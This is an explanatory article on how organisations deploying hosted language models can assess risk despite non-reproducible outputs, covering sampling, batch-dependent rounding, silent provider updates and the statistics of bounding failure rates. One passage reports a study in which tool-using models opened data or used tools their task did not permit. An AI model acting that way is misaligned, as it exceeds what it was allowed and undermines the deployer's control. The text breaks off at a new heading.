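# Whether organisations can meaningfully assess the risks of AI models whose behaviour is not reproducible

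## What does a deployer's risk assessment claim?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Most organisations that use such models rent access from the company that developed the model (the provider) or from a company that serves it over the internet (the host, which may also be the provider). An organisation that uses a rented model in its own products or offices is a deployer. Before switching the system on, a deployer normally has to judge, without seeing inside the model, what could go wrong, how often, and how much harm it would do.

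Two features of hosted models make that judgment hard. The same question can get different answers, partly because the software selects words with some randomness. The provider can also change the model, or the system around it, after the deployer has signed the assessment. A customer who gets an odd answer cannot tell which of these has happened. They are separate problems because random variation leaves the overall pattern of answers stable, whereas a change by the provider can alter it.

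### From the customer's question to the answer

A hypothetical insurer has an AI assistant that answers policyholders' questions about cover. A customer writes that a pipe burst while she was away and asks whether her policy pays for the damage.

The insurer's own software first searches the insurer's documents for passages about water damage, a step that engineers call retrieval. It adds those passages to the customer's message and to a system prompt, the standing instructions that the insurer wrote for the assistant. It may also give the model tools, such as a function that looks up the customer's policy. The insurer controls all of this, or at least chose the contractor who built it. The software then sends the combined input to the hosted model through an API, the interface that connects the two systems.

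From here until the answer returns, the request passes through systems that the provider and the host control between them, and the insurer sees none of it. The host may screen the text for harmful content, as Microsoft does in its Azure OpenAI service. A routing program may choose which version of the model handles the request. Serving software groups the request with those of other customers and runs it through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the provider set during training and that determine the probability of each possible next word. A second filter may check the answer before it goes back to the insurer.

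Later changes can happen at any of these points. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish a model layer, which holds the weights, from a system layer, which includes system prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computing used for each answer. They add a surface layer for differences between a provider's public chatbot and its API. They observe that governance rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes happen in the other two layers.

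The insurer and the provider also share control over the model's behaviour. The insurer writes the system prompt, but some of the provider's rules take precedence over it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that developers and users cannot override and defaults that they can. In the same paper, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the published rules. An instruction such as "never promise payment" therefore makes a promise less likely but does not rule it out.

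The host can also change how a model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall report that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models through two routes each, asking them to judge whether documents for a medical device met a requirement and to quote the evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times in a day. One small Anthropic model cited differing passages on 11 of the prompts through Anthropic's API, but on only one through Amazon's service. The other six models showed no detectable difference between routes. The one exception still supports Suzuki's conclusion that a record naming only the model fails to identify what was validated. The insurer also has to record the host, the settings, the system prompt and the document collection.

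Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of who is accountable for language models' errors, that no single party sees the whole arrangement. The provider does not know the insurer's policies, and its filters are unknown to the insurer.

### Likelihood, severity, use and period

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the same two quantities. Both mean little until the assessor states what the system is for and how long the estimate should hold. A deployer's risk assessment is therefore a claim about the likelihood and severity of a particular harm, for a stated use over a stated period.

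The insurer can fill in each part:

- The use is answering policyholders' questions, 200,000 conversations a year.
- The harm is wrongly telling a customer that a loss is covered.
- The insurer tolerates this in 0.1% of conversations, or 200 cases a year.
- Each case costs $500 on average.

The yearly cost at the tolerated rate of 0.1% is then 200,000 × 0.001 × $500, or $100,000. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It lets each organisation set its own level, so another insurer could reasonably choose 0.01%.

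Most of these figures come from the insurer's own business. It can count conversations and estimate the $500 average from its claims and complaints records. That average may obscure a few very expensive cases, and the insurer should not expect to pass on their costs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the idea that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

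The failure rate, by contrast, depends on what customers ask and how good the insurer's documents are, but also on how the provider's hosted model interprets them. The provider's test results are of limited help, because a developer's measures of risk may not match the deployer's, as NIST warns, and laboratory results may differ from those in real use. For example, a provider might report how often its model invents facts, while the insurer needs to know how often the model misinterprets an exclusion for gradual leaks.

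Asking the provider may not supply the missing information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on AI supply chains, gives three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may not know about risks that arose earlier. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise they have created a risk. A risk may also arise only when separate components are combined in the deployer's product. In the insurer's case, a filter that removes medical details could be harmless in general but still delete the one sentence that decides a travel claim.

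Finally, the period an assessment covers depends on both the deployer and the provider. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which concerns information security, lets organisations decide how long an assessment's results can support decisions. In its example, an assessment of a security control may stay relevant only until the next release of the product that provides the control. Such time limits work best when the provider announces new releases.

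### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People who complain that a model is not reproducible may mean that it lacks one of three properties. The strictest is repeatability, which means that the same input produces the identical output again. A looser one is distributional stability, which means that single answers differ but the mix of answers, and so the failure rate, stays the same over many runs. The third is that either of these properties still holds months later.

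Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between identical outputs and stable distributions in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They consider identical outputs valuable for debugging and some audits, but argue that the distribution usually matters more. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) goes further, calling the demand for bit-identical output a standard inherited from an older kind of computing.

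They are right about the insurer's yearly loss. Suppose one version of the assistant always gives the wrong answer to one customer question in a thousand, even though its answers are perfectly repeatable, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on every question. Both produce about 200 cases a year and cost about $100,000. But the repeatable version misleads everyone who asks one of the questions it gets wrong, which concentrates the harm and makes the fault easier to find.

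Even if the rate stays at 0.1%, the number of cases will vary around 200 from year to year. If conversations are independent, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √(200,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 14, so about 19 years in 20 would have between 172 and 228 cases. A year with 215 cases is therefore no evidence that anything has changed.

Other claims do need identical outputs, or something to replace them. Suppose the insurer edits its system prompt and one test answer changes. If the system is repeatable, the edit caused the change. Otherwise, as Suzuki notes, nobody can distinguish a single changed answer from ordinary variation without running the test many times before and after the edit.

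| What the insurer wants to claim | What it needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning this customer's question shows how the assistant reached its answer | Repeatability | Until any complaint or audit is over |
| Our edit changed these particular answers | Repeatability, or many runs on each side of the edit | The days of the comparison |
| The assistant's failure rate is now below 0.1% | Distributional stability | The days of the test |
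| We should expect about 200 cases this year | Distributional stability | The whole year |

The insurer needs only a saved transcript to establish what the assistant told a customer, so complaints are easier to handle than they appear in the first row. Repeatability matters when somebody wants to recreate the answer and study its cause.

Hosted models cause the most trouble in the last column. Some APIs accept settings that reduce randomness, but these work only within one snapshot, meaning one fixed version of a model. Abraham and Bucknall stress that such settings don't guarantee the host will still be serving that snapshot later. In a small example that Suzuki found, one Google model gave the same verdict in all five runs of every prompt within each day, so a one-day test would have recorded its verdicts as stable. But on the second day, under the same model name, its verdict had changed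 on one prompt through one route and on two through the other.

A model's performance can also vary over a day or week while its long-run average stays stable. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score showed no significant trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles that accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their series. The study covered only one problem and one model, so it does not show how common such cycles are. They affect how the insurer should test its assistant, because if the assistant makes more errors on Monday mornings, a trial run on Sunday night will understate the yearly error rate, even if that rate never changes.

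Researchers who repeat each other's experiments have run into the same problem. The ACM, the main professional body for computing, calls a result reproducible when another team obtains it with the same measuring system, and replicable when another team obtains it with a different one. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) finds that repeating a study on a commercial model may fit neither definition, because the model may have changed since the original study.

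### The dispute over what an assessment is worth

A sceptic can accept everything above about failure rates and still reject the yearly claim, because however many conversations the insurer tests in January, it learns only about the system that existed in January. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the system answering an API call is the one in the published safety evaluation. They use the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. *Instability in foundation model behaviour*, guidance from the financial-industry software foundation FINOS, points out that a firm that relies completely on the provider's evaluation is trusting the provider again each time the version changes.

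For example, if the insurer correctly measures a rate of 0.1% and an unannounced change on 1 July raises it to 0.3%, the year ends with 100 cases from the first half and 300 from the second, at a cost of $200,000. More testing in January would not have helped. The sceptic adds that the insurer can't work out the chance of such a change from its own data, because another company makes that decision for its own commercial reasons.

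The opposing case is that institutions routinely assess risks without needing the identical event to happen twice. Insurers price fire cover from the rate of fires across many houses, even though no two fires are alike. Drug regulators approve a medicine based on how often trial patients have side effects, without knowing which future patients will have them, and they keep collecting reports after approval.

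Some insurers have extended this reasoning to AI. Armilla, which Lloyd's lists as a coverholder (a firm that can issue policies on behalf of insurers in the London market), sells cover for losses from AI errors. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a single mistake does not trigger a payment, but the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, tripling its error rate. Armilla is therefore insuring against an event that the sceptic calls unknowable, and it says it assesses how likely a model is to degrade before insuring it. Armilla's willingness to bet on such estimates does not yet show that they are good.

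One weakness in the comparison with fires and medicines is that a change to a hosted model can reach every conversation at once, so having many customers doesn't protect the insurer against it. A fire in one house usually doesn't damage the others, and a tablet's formula stays the same unless the manufacturer changes it under a regulator's supervision. Defenders of assessment can answer that the damage from a model change builds up gradually. If the rate is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the insurer has about eight extra cases a week, which together cost a little under $4,000. It loses less than $8,000 beyond what it planned for if it notices within two weeks, but $200,000 if it takes a year.

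## Why does the same model answer the same question differently?

Suppose the customer with the burst pipe sends her question twice and gets two different answers, although nobody has changed the system in between. There are two likely causes. The software is designed to pick words partly at random, and the underlying arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how busy the host's machines are. A deployer can often switch off the random picks but can rarely control the arithmetic.

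### Random picks

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula for n tokens in this form:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(y₁ / T) + exp(y₂ / T) + … + exp(yₙ / T)]

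Here yᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more lopsided when it is low. Suppose the insurer's assistant has written "This damage is" and only three tokens can follow:

| Temperature | "covered" (score 2) | "usually" (score 1) | "excluded" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
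| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes answers more uniform but not more accurate. If the policy excludes the damage, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of drawing the right word from 9% to under 2%.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Some APIs also accept a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random-number generator so that it repeats the same draws.

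Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each step of a 100-token answer, the software will pick it every time in only about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Providers accept this variation because some randomness in picking tokens is useful. Joshi and colleagues explain that always picking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, and that models do better at mathematics when the software samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

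A deployer may not be able to control a model's temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set it, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) checked how much the results varied by giving the model the same task three times. The success rate was close to 96% in every run. The model produced the same number of valid test cases each time for 33 of the task's 43 requirements, but the number changed for the other ten. Three runs are too few to show that the overall rate would always be this stable.

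### What is left at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so its text varies only when the scores do. The scores differ slightly between runs because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers with this kind of rounding for every token it writes.

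*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time. A common explanation for why the order of calculations changes is therefore mostly wrong. It holds that GPUs do many calculations at once and the partial results arrive in an unpredictable sequence.

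The batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, does change. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then combine the pieces, which changes the order of the additions.

Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. A surge in their requests can therefore change the wording of the insurer's answer, even though no information passes between them and the insurer. A calculation is batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result whatever the batch size. Most serving software has not used batch-invariant calculations.

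The rounding usually makes no difference, because the most likely token stays the same. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed token can make the rest of the two answers differ.

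Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so answers can differ in wording without differing in substance. When the lab switched to batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

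The fix made the model slower. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software. The fix can also delay answers for customers who don't need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of eleven required it, the whole batch ran 56% slower. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why hosts have largely kept such modes for debugging and verification.

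The slowdown from making output repeatable has shrunk quickly since then. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to controlled sizes and handles 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant methods. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) produces repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes already in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs.

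Those existing modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched scores in both when it varied the batch size and other details of how the server splits up and reuses its work. None of this looks permanent, since hosts can increasingly sell repeatable answers if they want to, but an insurer that rents a model cannot make its answers repeatable itself.

### How far the answers move

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran every test at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats, including BF16, which is commonly used to serve models and keeps between two and three significant digits, and FP32, which keeps about seven.

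Their best-known result is that one model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The test was a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

The text varied far more than the score. In BF16, answers to over 90% of the problems in the 500-problem set diverged at some point across the set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles both memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

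This is a reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers, so small differences have more room to grow. The two models in the study that answer directly had standard deviations of under two points, even on the 30-problem competition.

Yuan and colleagues controlled their own machines, which a deployer normally can't do. Atil and colleagues tested hosted models, as customers use them. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. Two typical runs would differ by less, and all five models are now old, but the variation is enough to make a single test score unreliable.

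The study also reports a gap of up to 70% between the share of questions that at least one of the ten runs got right and the share that all ten got right. No two runs differed by that much.

How much the variation matters depends heavily on the task. When GPT-4o had to pick the funniest alteration of a band or film name, it chose the same option in all ten runs on 95% of questions, although there was no question on which all ten responses had identical text. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time on only half the questions. Longer answers were generally less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest of the five models on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimisations, its output was repeatable, which fits the explanation that batching causes the variation.

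Systems that take several steps and use tools also vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times under identical settings and found that temperature zero never reduced the variation in their success rates and sometimes increased it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 attempts at software tasks. The insurer's assistant is partly such a system, because it uses a tool to look up policies.

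The rounding may still matter when the assistant runs above temperature zero, even though its picks are then random anyway. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities instead of the finished text. It found that sharing a batch shifts them noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues expect this to affect sampled text too.

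Rounding may have little effect on an average score, however. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs of the 30-problem competition, one model's average varied less across set-ups in BF16 (a standard deviation of 0.37 points) than in the more precise FP32 (0.74). They attribute this to the small number of problems. The result also suggests that the deliberate randomness affected scores more than the rounding did. An insurer that wants to know its assistant's failure rate can then treat rounding as one more source of noise and average it out over repeated runs.

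### Should regulated firms insist on identical answers?

Some people in finance think averaging is not enough. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) propose that banks use only models with repeatable output for regulated work. They argue that a bank has to show that identical customers get identical decisions, and that auditors may ask it to reproduce a decision months or years later.

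Varying answers also cause engineering problems. Ordinary software tests rely on the same input giving the same output, and small instabilities build up when each step uses the output of the one before. Atil and colleagues calculate that a chain of four steps, each stable 95% of the time, is stable only 81% of the time.

To find out which models would qualify, Khatchadourian and Franco carried out 480 runs: five models, three tasks, two temperatures and 16 runs of each combination. The tasks were answering questions from banks' annual filings, writing database queries in the language SQL, and summarising information for clients in a fixed format. These are the shares of identical outputs at temperature zero:

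| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that models with seven or eight billion weights suit all regulated tasks and that the 120-billion-weight model is "non-compliant". Most of the models that failed at all did worst on the task in the first column. That task is the most like the insurer's, because the insurer's assistant also answers from retrieved documents.

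But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Even when all 16 outputs were identical, the study's confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 80.6%. Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models that passed.

Their explanation that repeatability gets worse as models get bigger is also doubtful, because Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice the size of the one that failed. Fu and colleagues found that batching changes different models' probabilities by similar amounts, so the differences in stability probably come from how often a model has two plausible next tokens and how long its answers are.

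Small models don't always give repeatable answers either. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested 26 small and medium models on multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. The small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, often at low temperatures, although their overall accuracy barely changed between repetitions. In a follow-up study, *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a new task, deciding what to do about faulty financial records. The model had scored 100% in the first study, but on this task it repeated its decision in only 94% of cases, even at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

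Even if a firm finds a repeatable model, that model may repeat its mistakes. Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured repeatability, not correctness, and the follow-up states, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement".

A model can also repeat a decision but reach it differently, which an auditor who compares only the decisions would miss. In Khatchadourian's test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the model made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the faulty records, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For one record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a human. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) builds on this work and treats repeating a verdict, following the rule and completing the work as separate things to test.

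Another weakness is that customers describe the same situation in different words. One policyholder writes that a pipe burst while she was away, and another that he came back from holiday to a flooded kitchen. Repeatability doesn't guarantee them the same answer, because a new wording changes the scores directly and can switch a close decision between "covered" and "excluded". Joshi and colleagues argue that models which look perfectly reliable on one standard wording can fail on paraphrases. Some of the paper's results are simulated, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. The problem still weakens the argument from fairness, because treating like customers alike requires giving the same answer to the same situation, however they describe it.

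Settings also can't stop a provider from retiring a snapshot, so an auditor who reruns a decision two years later may be using a different model. The record of the settings can be wrong too. Khatchadourian found that his logs listed a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, although his software had sent no temperature and the models had run on the provider's default. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers can control all of these things, so it can realistically aim for repeatability over several years.

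Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that repeatable output makes testing itself misleading. A model has a range of possible answers to each question, and greedy decoding shows only one of them. Suppose a question has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer. If the greedy answer is harmless, a test at temperature zero will show no risk, however often the tester repeats it. With 16 randomly sampled answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

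How much this should worry the insurer depends on the setting its live assistant uses. If the insurer tests at zero but runs the assistant at 0.7, the objection is right, and about ten in every thousand customers who ask that question will get the harmful answer the test never showed. If the assistant also runs at zero, and the host's arithmetic is repeatable, nobody who uses that exact wording will get the harmful answer.

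Temperature zero can make the results for other questions worse. If random sampling gives the wrong answer to about 60 customers in 100, temperature zero will probably give it to all of them. The setting can therefore raise or lower the overall failure rate. To find out which, the insurer has to test at the live setting, with the varied wordings that policyholders really use and enough runs to estimate a rate.

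## How many tests does it take to bound a failure rate?

Random variation alone does not stop the insurer from assessing its assistant, because the failure rate can stay steady while single answers vary. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 models that could use tools opened data or used tools that their task did not permit. The share of runs in which this happened ranged from about 3% to about 60% across models, but each model's share varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation below two percentage points.

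The insurer's assessment does rest on three premises:

- The test questions represent what customers really ask.
- The insurer knows how far the result of one test predicts the result of another.
- Customers use the same system that the insurer tested.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability counts only while operating conditions stay materially unchanged. If all three premises are true, the insurer can calculate how many tests it needs.

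### What a clean test shows

Suppose the insurer draws 300 questions at random from past customer messages, puts each to the assistant once and finds no wrong promise of cover. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, each test has a chance of 1 − p of passing, and n independent tests have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all passing. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution to

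(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p for small p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Tests, all clean | Highest rate not ruled out | Rule of three | Cases a year at that rate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 19,000 | $9.5 million |
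| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 2,000 | $1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 200 | $100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 20 | $10,000 |

The 300 clean tests are therefore consistent with a rate of wrong promises up to ten times the insurer's limit of 0.1%. The insurer needs about 3,000 clean tests to support that limit. The 5% means that an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20. It is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate exceeds 0.1%, which also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe before the tests.

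A good assistant can fail such a strict test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half of what the insurer tolerates, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 3,000 questions without a failure. At 0.02%, the chance is 55%. The insurer can make the test fairer by asking more questions and allowing a few failures. If it allows up to three, it needs about 7,750 tests to support the 0.1% limit, and an assistant with a rate of 0.02% would pass about 93% of the time. The insurer should set the number of tests and allowed failures in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks acceptable, a bad assistant's chance of passing rises above 5%.

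If the insurer saw six failures in 3,000 tests, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. That is 150 to 870 failures a year, so the insurer still couldn't say whether the assistant meets its limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes some critics' view that a clean result on an AI safety test is close to worthless, and calculates when it is informative. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model has a given failure rate or that it has half that rate, and works out how far each possible test result should shift the odds between them. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. Below a rate of about 0.13%, the result with one failure carries more. This threshold falls as the number of prompts rises. With 3,000 prompts it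 is about 0.02%, so at the insurer's limit of 0.1% a clean result would be stronger evidence than a result with one failure.

### Why 300 questions run ten times are not 3,000 tests

The insurer could put its 300 questions to the assistant ten times each, which is less work than collecting 3,000 realistic questions but usually reveals less, because repeated runs of one question tend to turn out alike. If the assistant always misreads the exclusion for gradual leaks, it will fail all ten runs of a question about a gradual leak, but if none of the 300 questions concerns gradual leaks, repeating them won't reveal the fault.

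Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per question, and r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the runs of one question are. r is 0 if a rerun is as informative as a new question, and 1 if every rerun gives the same result as the first. With ten runs and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent tests. If none of the answers is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.55%, or 1,100 cases a year.

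Running each question 100 times would hardly help. With more runs, the value of each question approaches that of 1/r independent tests, so at r = 0.5 the 300 questions can never be worth more than 600 independent tests.

Measured correlations are often this high or higher. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require a model to retrieve facts from several documents, which is close to what the insurer's assistant does. On multi-step assistant tasks, it reports 0.30 to 0.77. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave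 as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their settings, treating the ten as independent would make the reported standard error about 2.7 times too small.

If none of the 3,000 answers is a failure, the insurer can't estimate r, because there is no variation to divide between questions and runs. The figure of 545 then depends on an assumed value of r. The cautious choice is r = 1, which counts the 300 questions as 300 tests and puts the limit back at 1%. The insurer could instead use a value estimated from an earlier version of the assistant that did fail, or from a milder and more common kind of error, but it would have to assume that the serious failures cluster in the same way.

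Rewording a question may provide more information than rerunning it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on families of four closely related prompts, which differed in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. If the insurer's questions had similar correlations, four related versions of a question would be worth 2.5 to 3.1 independent tests, compared with 1.6 for four reruns at r = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the paper deliberately used prompts that at least one model had failed.

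Reruns are still useful for studying a particular question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority result of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and three runs did so on 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples per configuration from a small Google model and found that about 5.5% were unsafe, even at temperature zero. An insurer worried about one dangerous question should therefore ask it many times, but use most of its tests on different questions.

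No fixed number of reruns suits every purpose. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined how many runs it takes to measure differences in the brands that models recommend. For 250 distinct questions, one or two runs per question were enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that none of the measured differences come from chance. For five versions of a single question, five runs reached only 0.27. The first version of the study recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after finding they came from synthetic data. The corrected version recommends a small pilot, followed by a number of runs equal to four times the variance between reruns divided by the variance between questions.

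*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also uses measured variation to calculate how many runs are needed. One of its tasks needed far more runs than the others because the systems it compared had nearly the same score. Both calculations are for telling questions or systems apart. An insurer that wants to estimate a system's overall failure rate learns most from testing new questions, particularly when reruns of the same question give highly correlated results.

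### Right once and right every time

Published test scores can hide inconsistency, depending on how testers count repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its single-try score is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error.

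Kelly and colleagues applied both ideas to 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. They ran each prompt six times on each model, then estimated the model's chance of getting a whole family of four prompts right four times each, or 16 runs in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single runs and were certain to get at least one of the 16 right. Their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

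Small differences in single-try accuracy became large when all 16 runs had to succeed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time and half from prompts it got right only sometimes.

These figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which the insurer's assistant may never have to do. Individual human testers answered the original prompt of each family correctly 91% of the time, less often than the best models, but nobody measured how consistent the testers would be over 16 attempts.

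The insurer needs only the single-try rate to estimate its yearly loss. Consistency matters more if a customer asks several times and acts on the most favourable answer, or if one task requires many correct steps.

Consistency, like repeatability, does not imply correctness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A model that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 on that task, while one that fails all five scores 1, the maximum.

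This may help explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues, who counted only consistent success, generally found larger models more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues also found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. They left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well on average.

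### Twenty steps in a row

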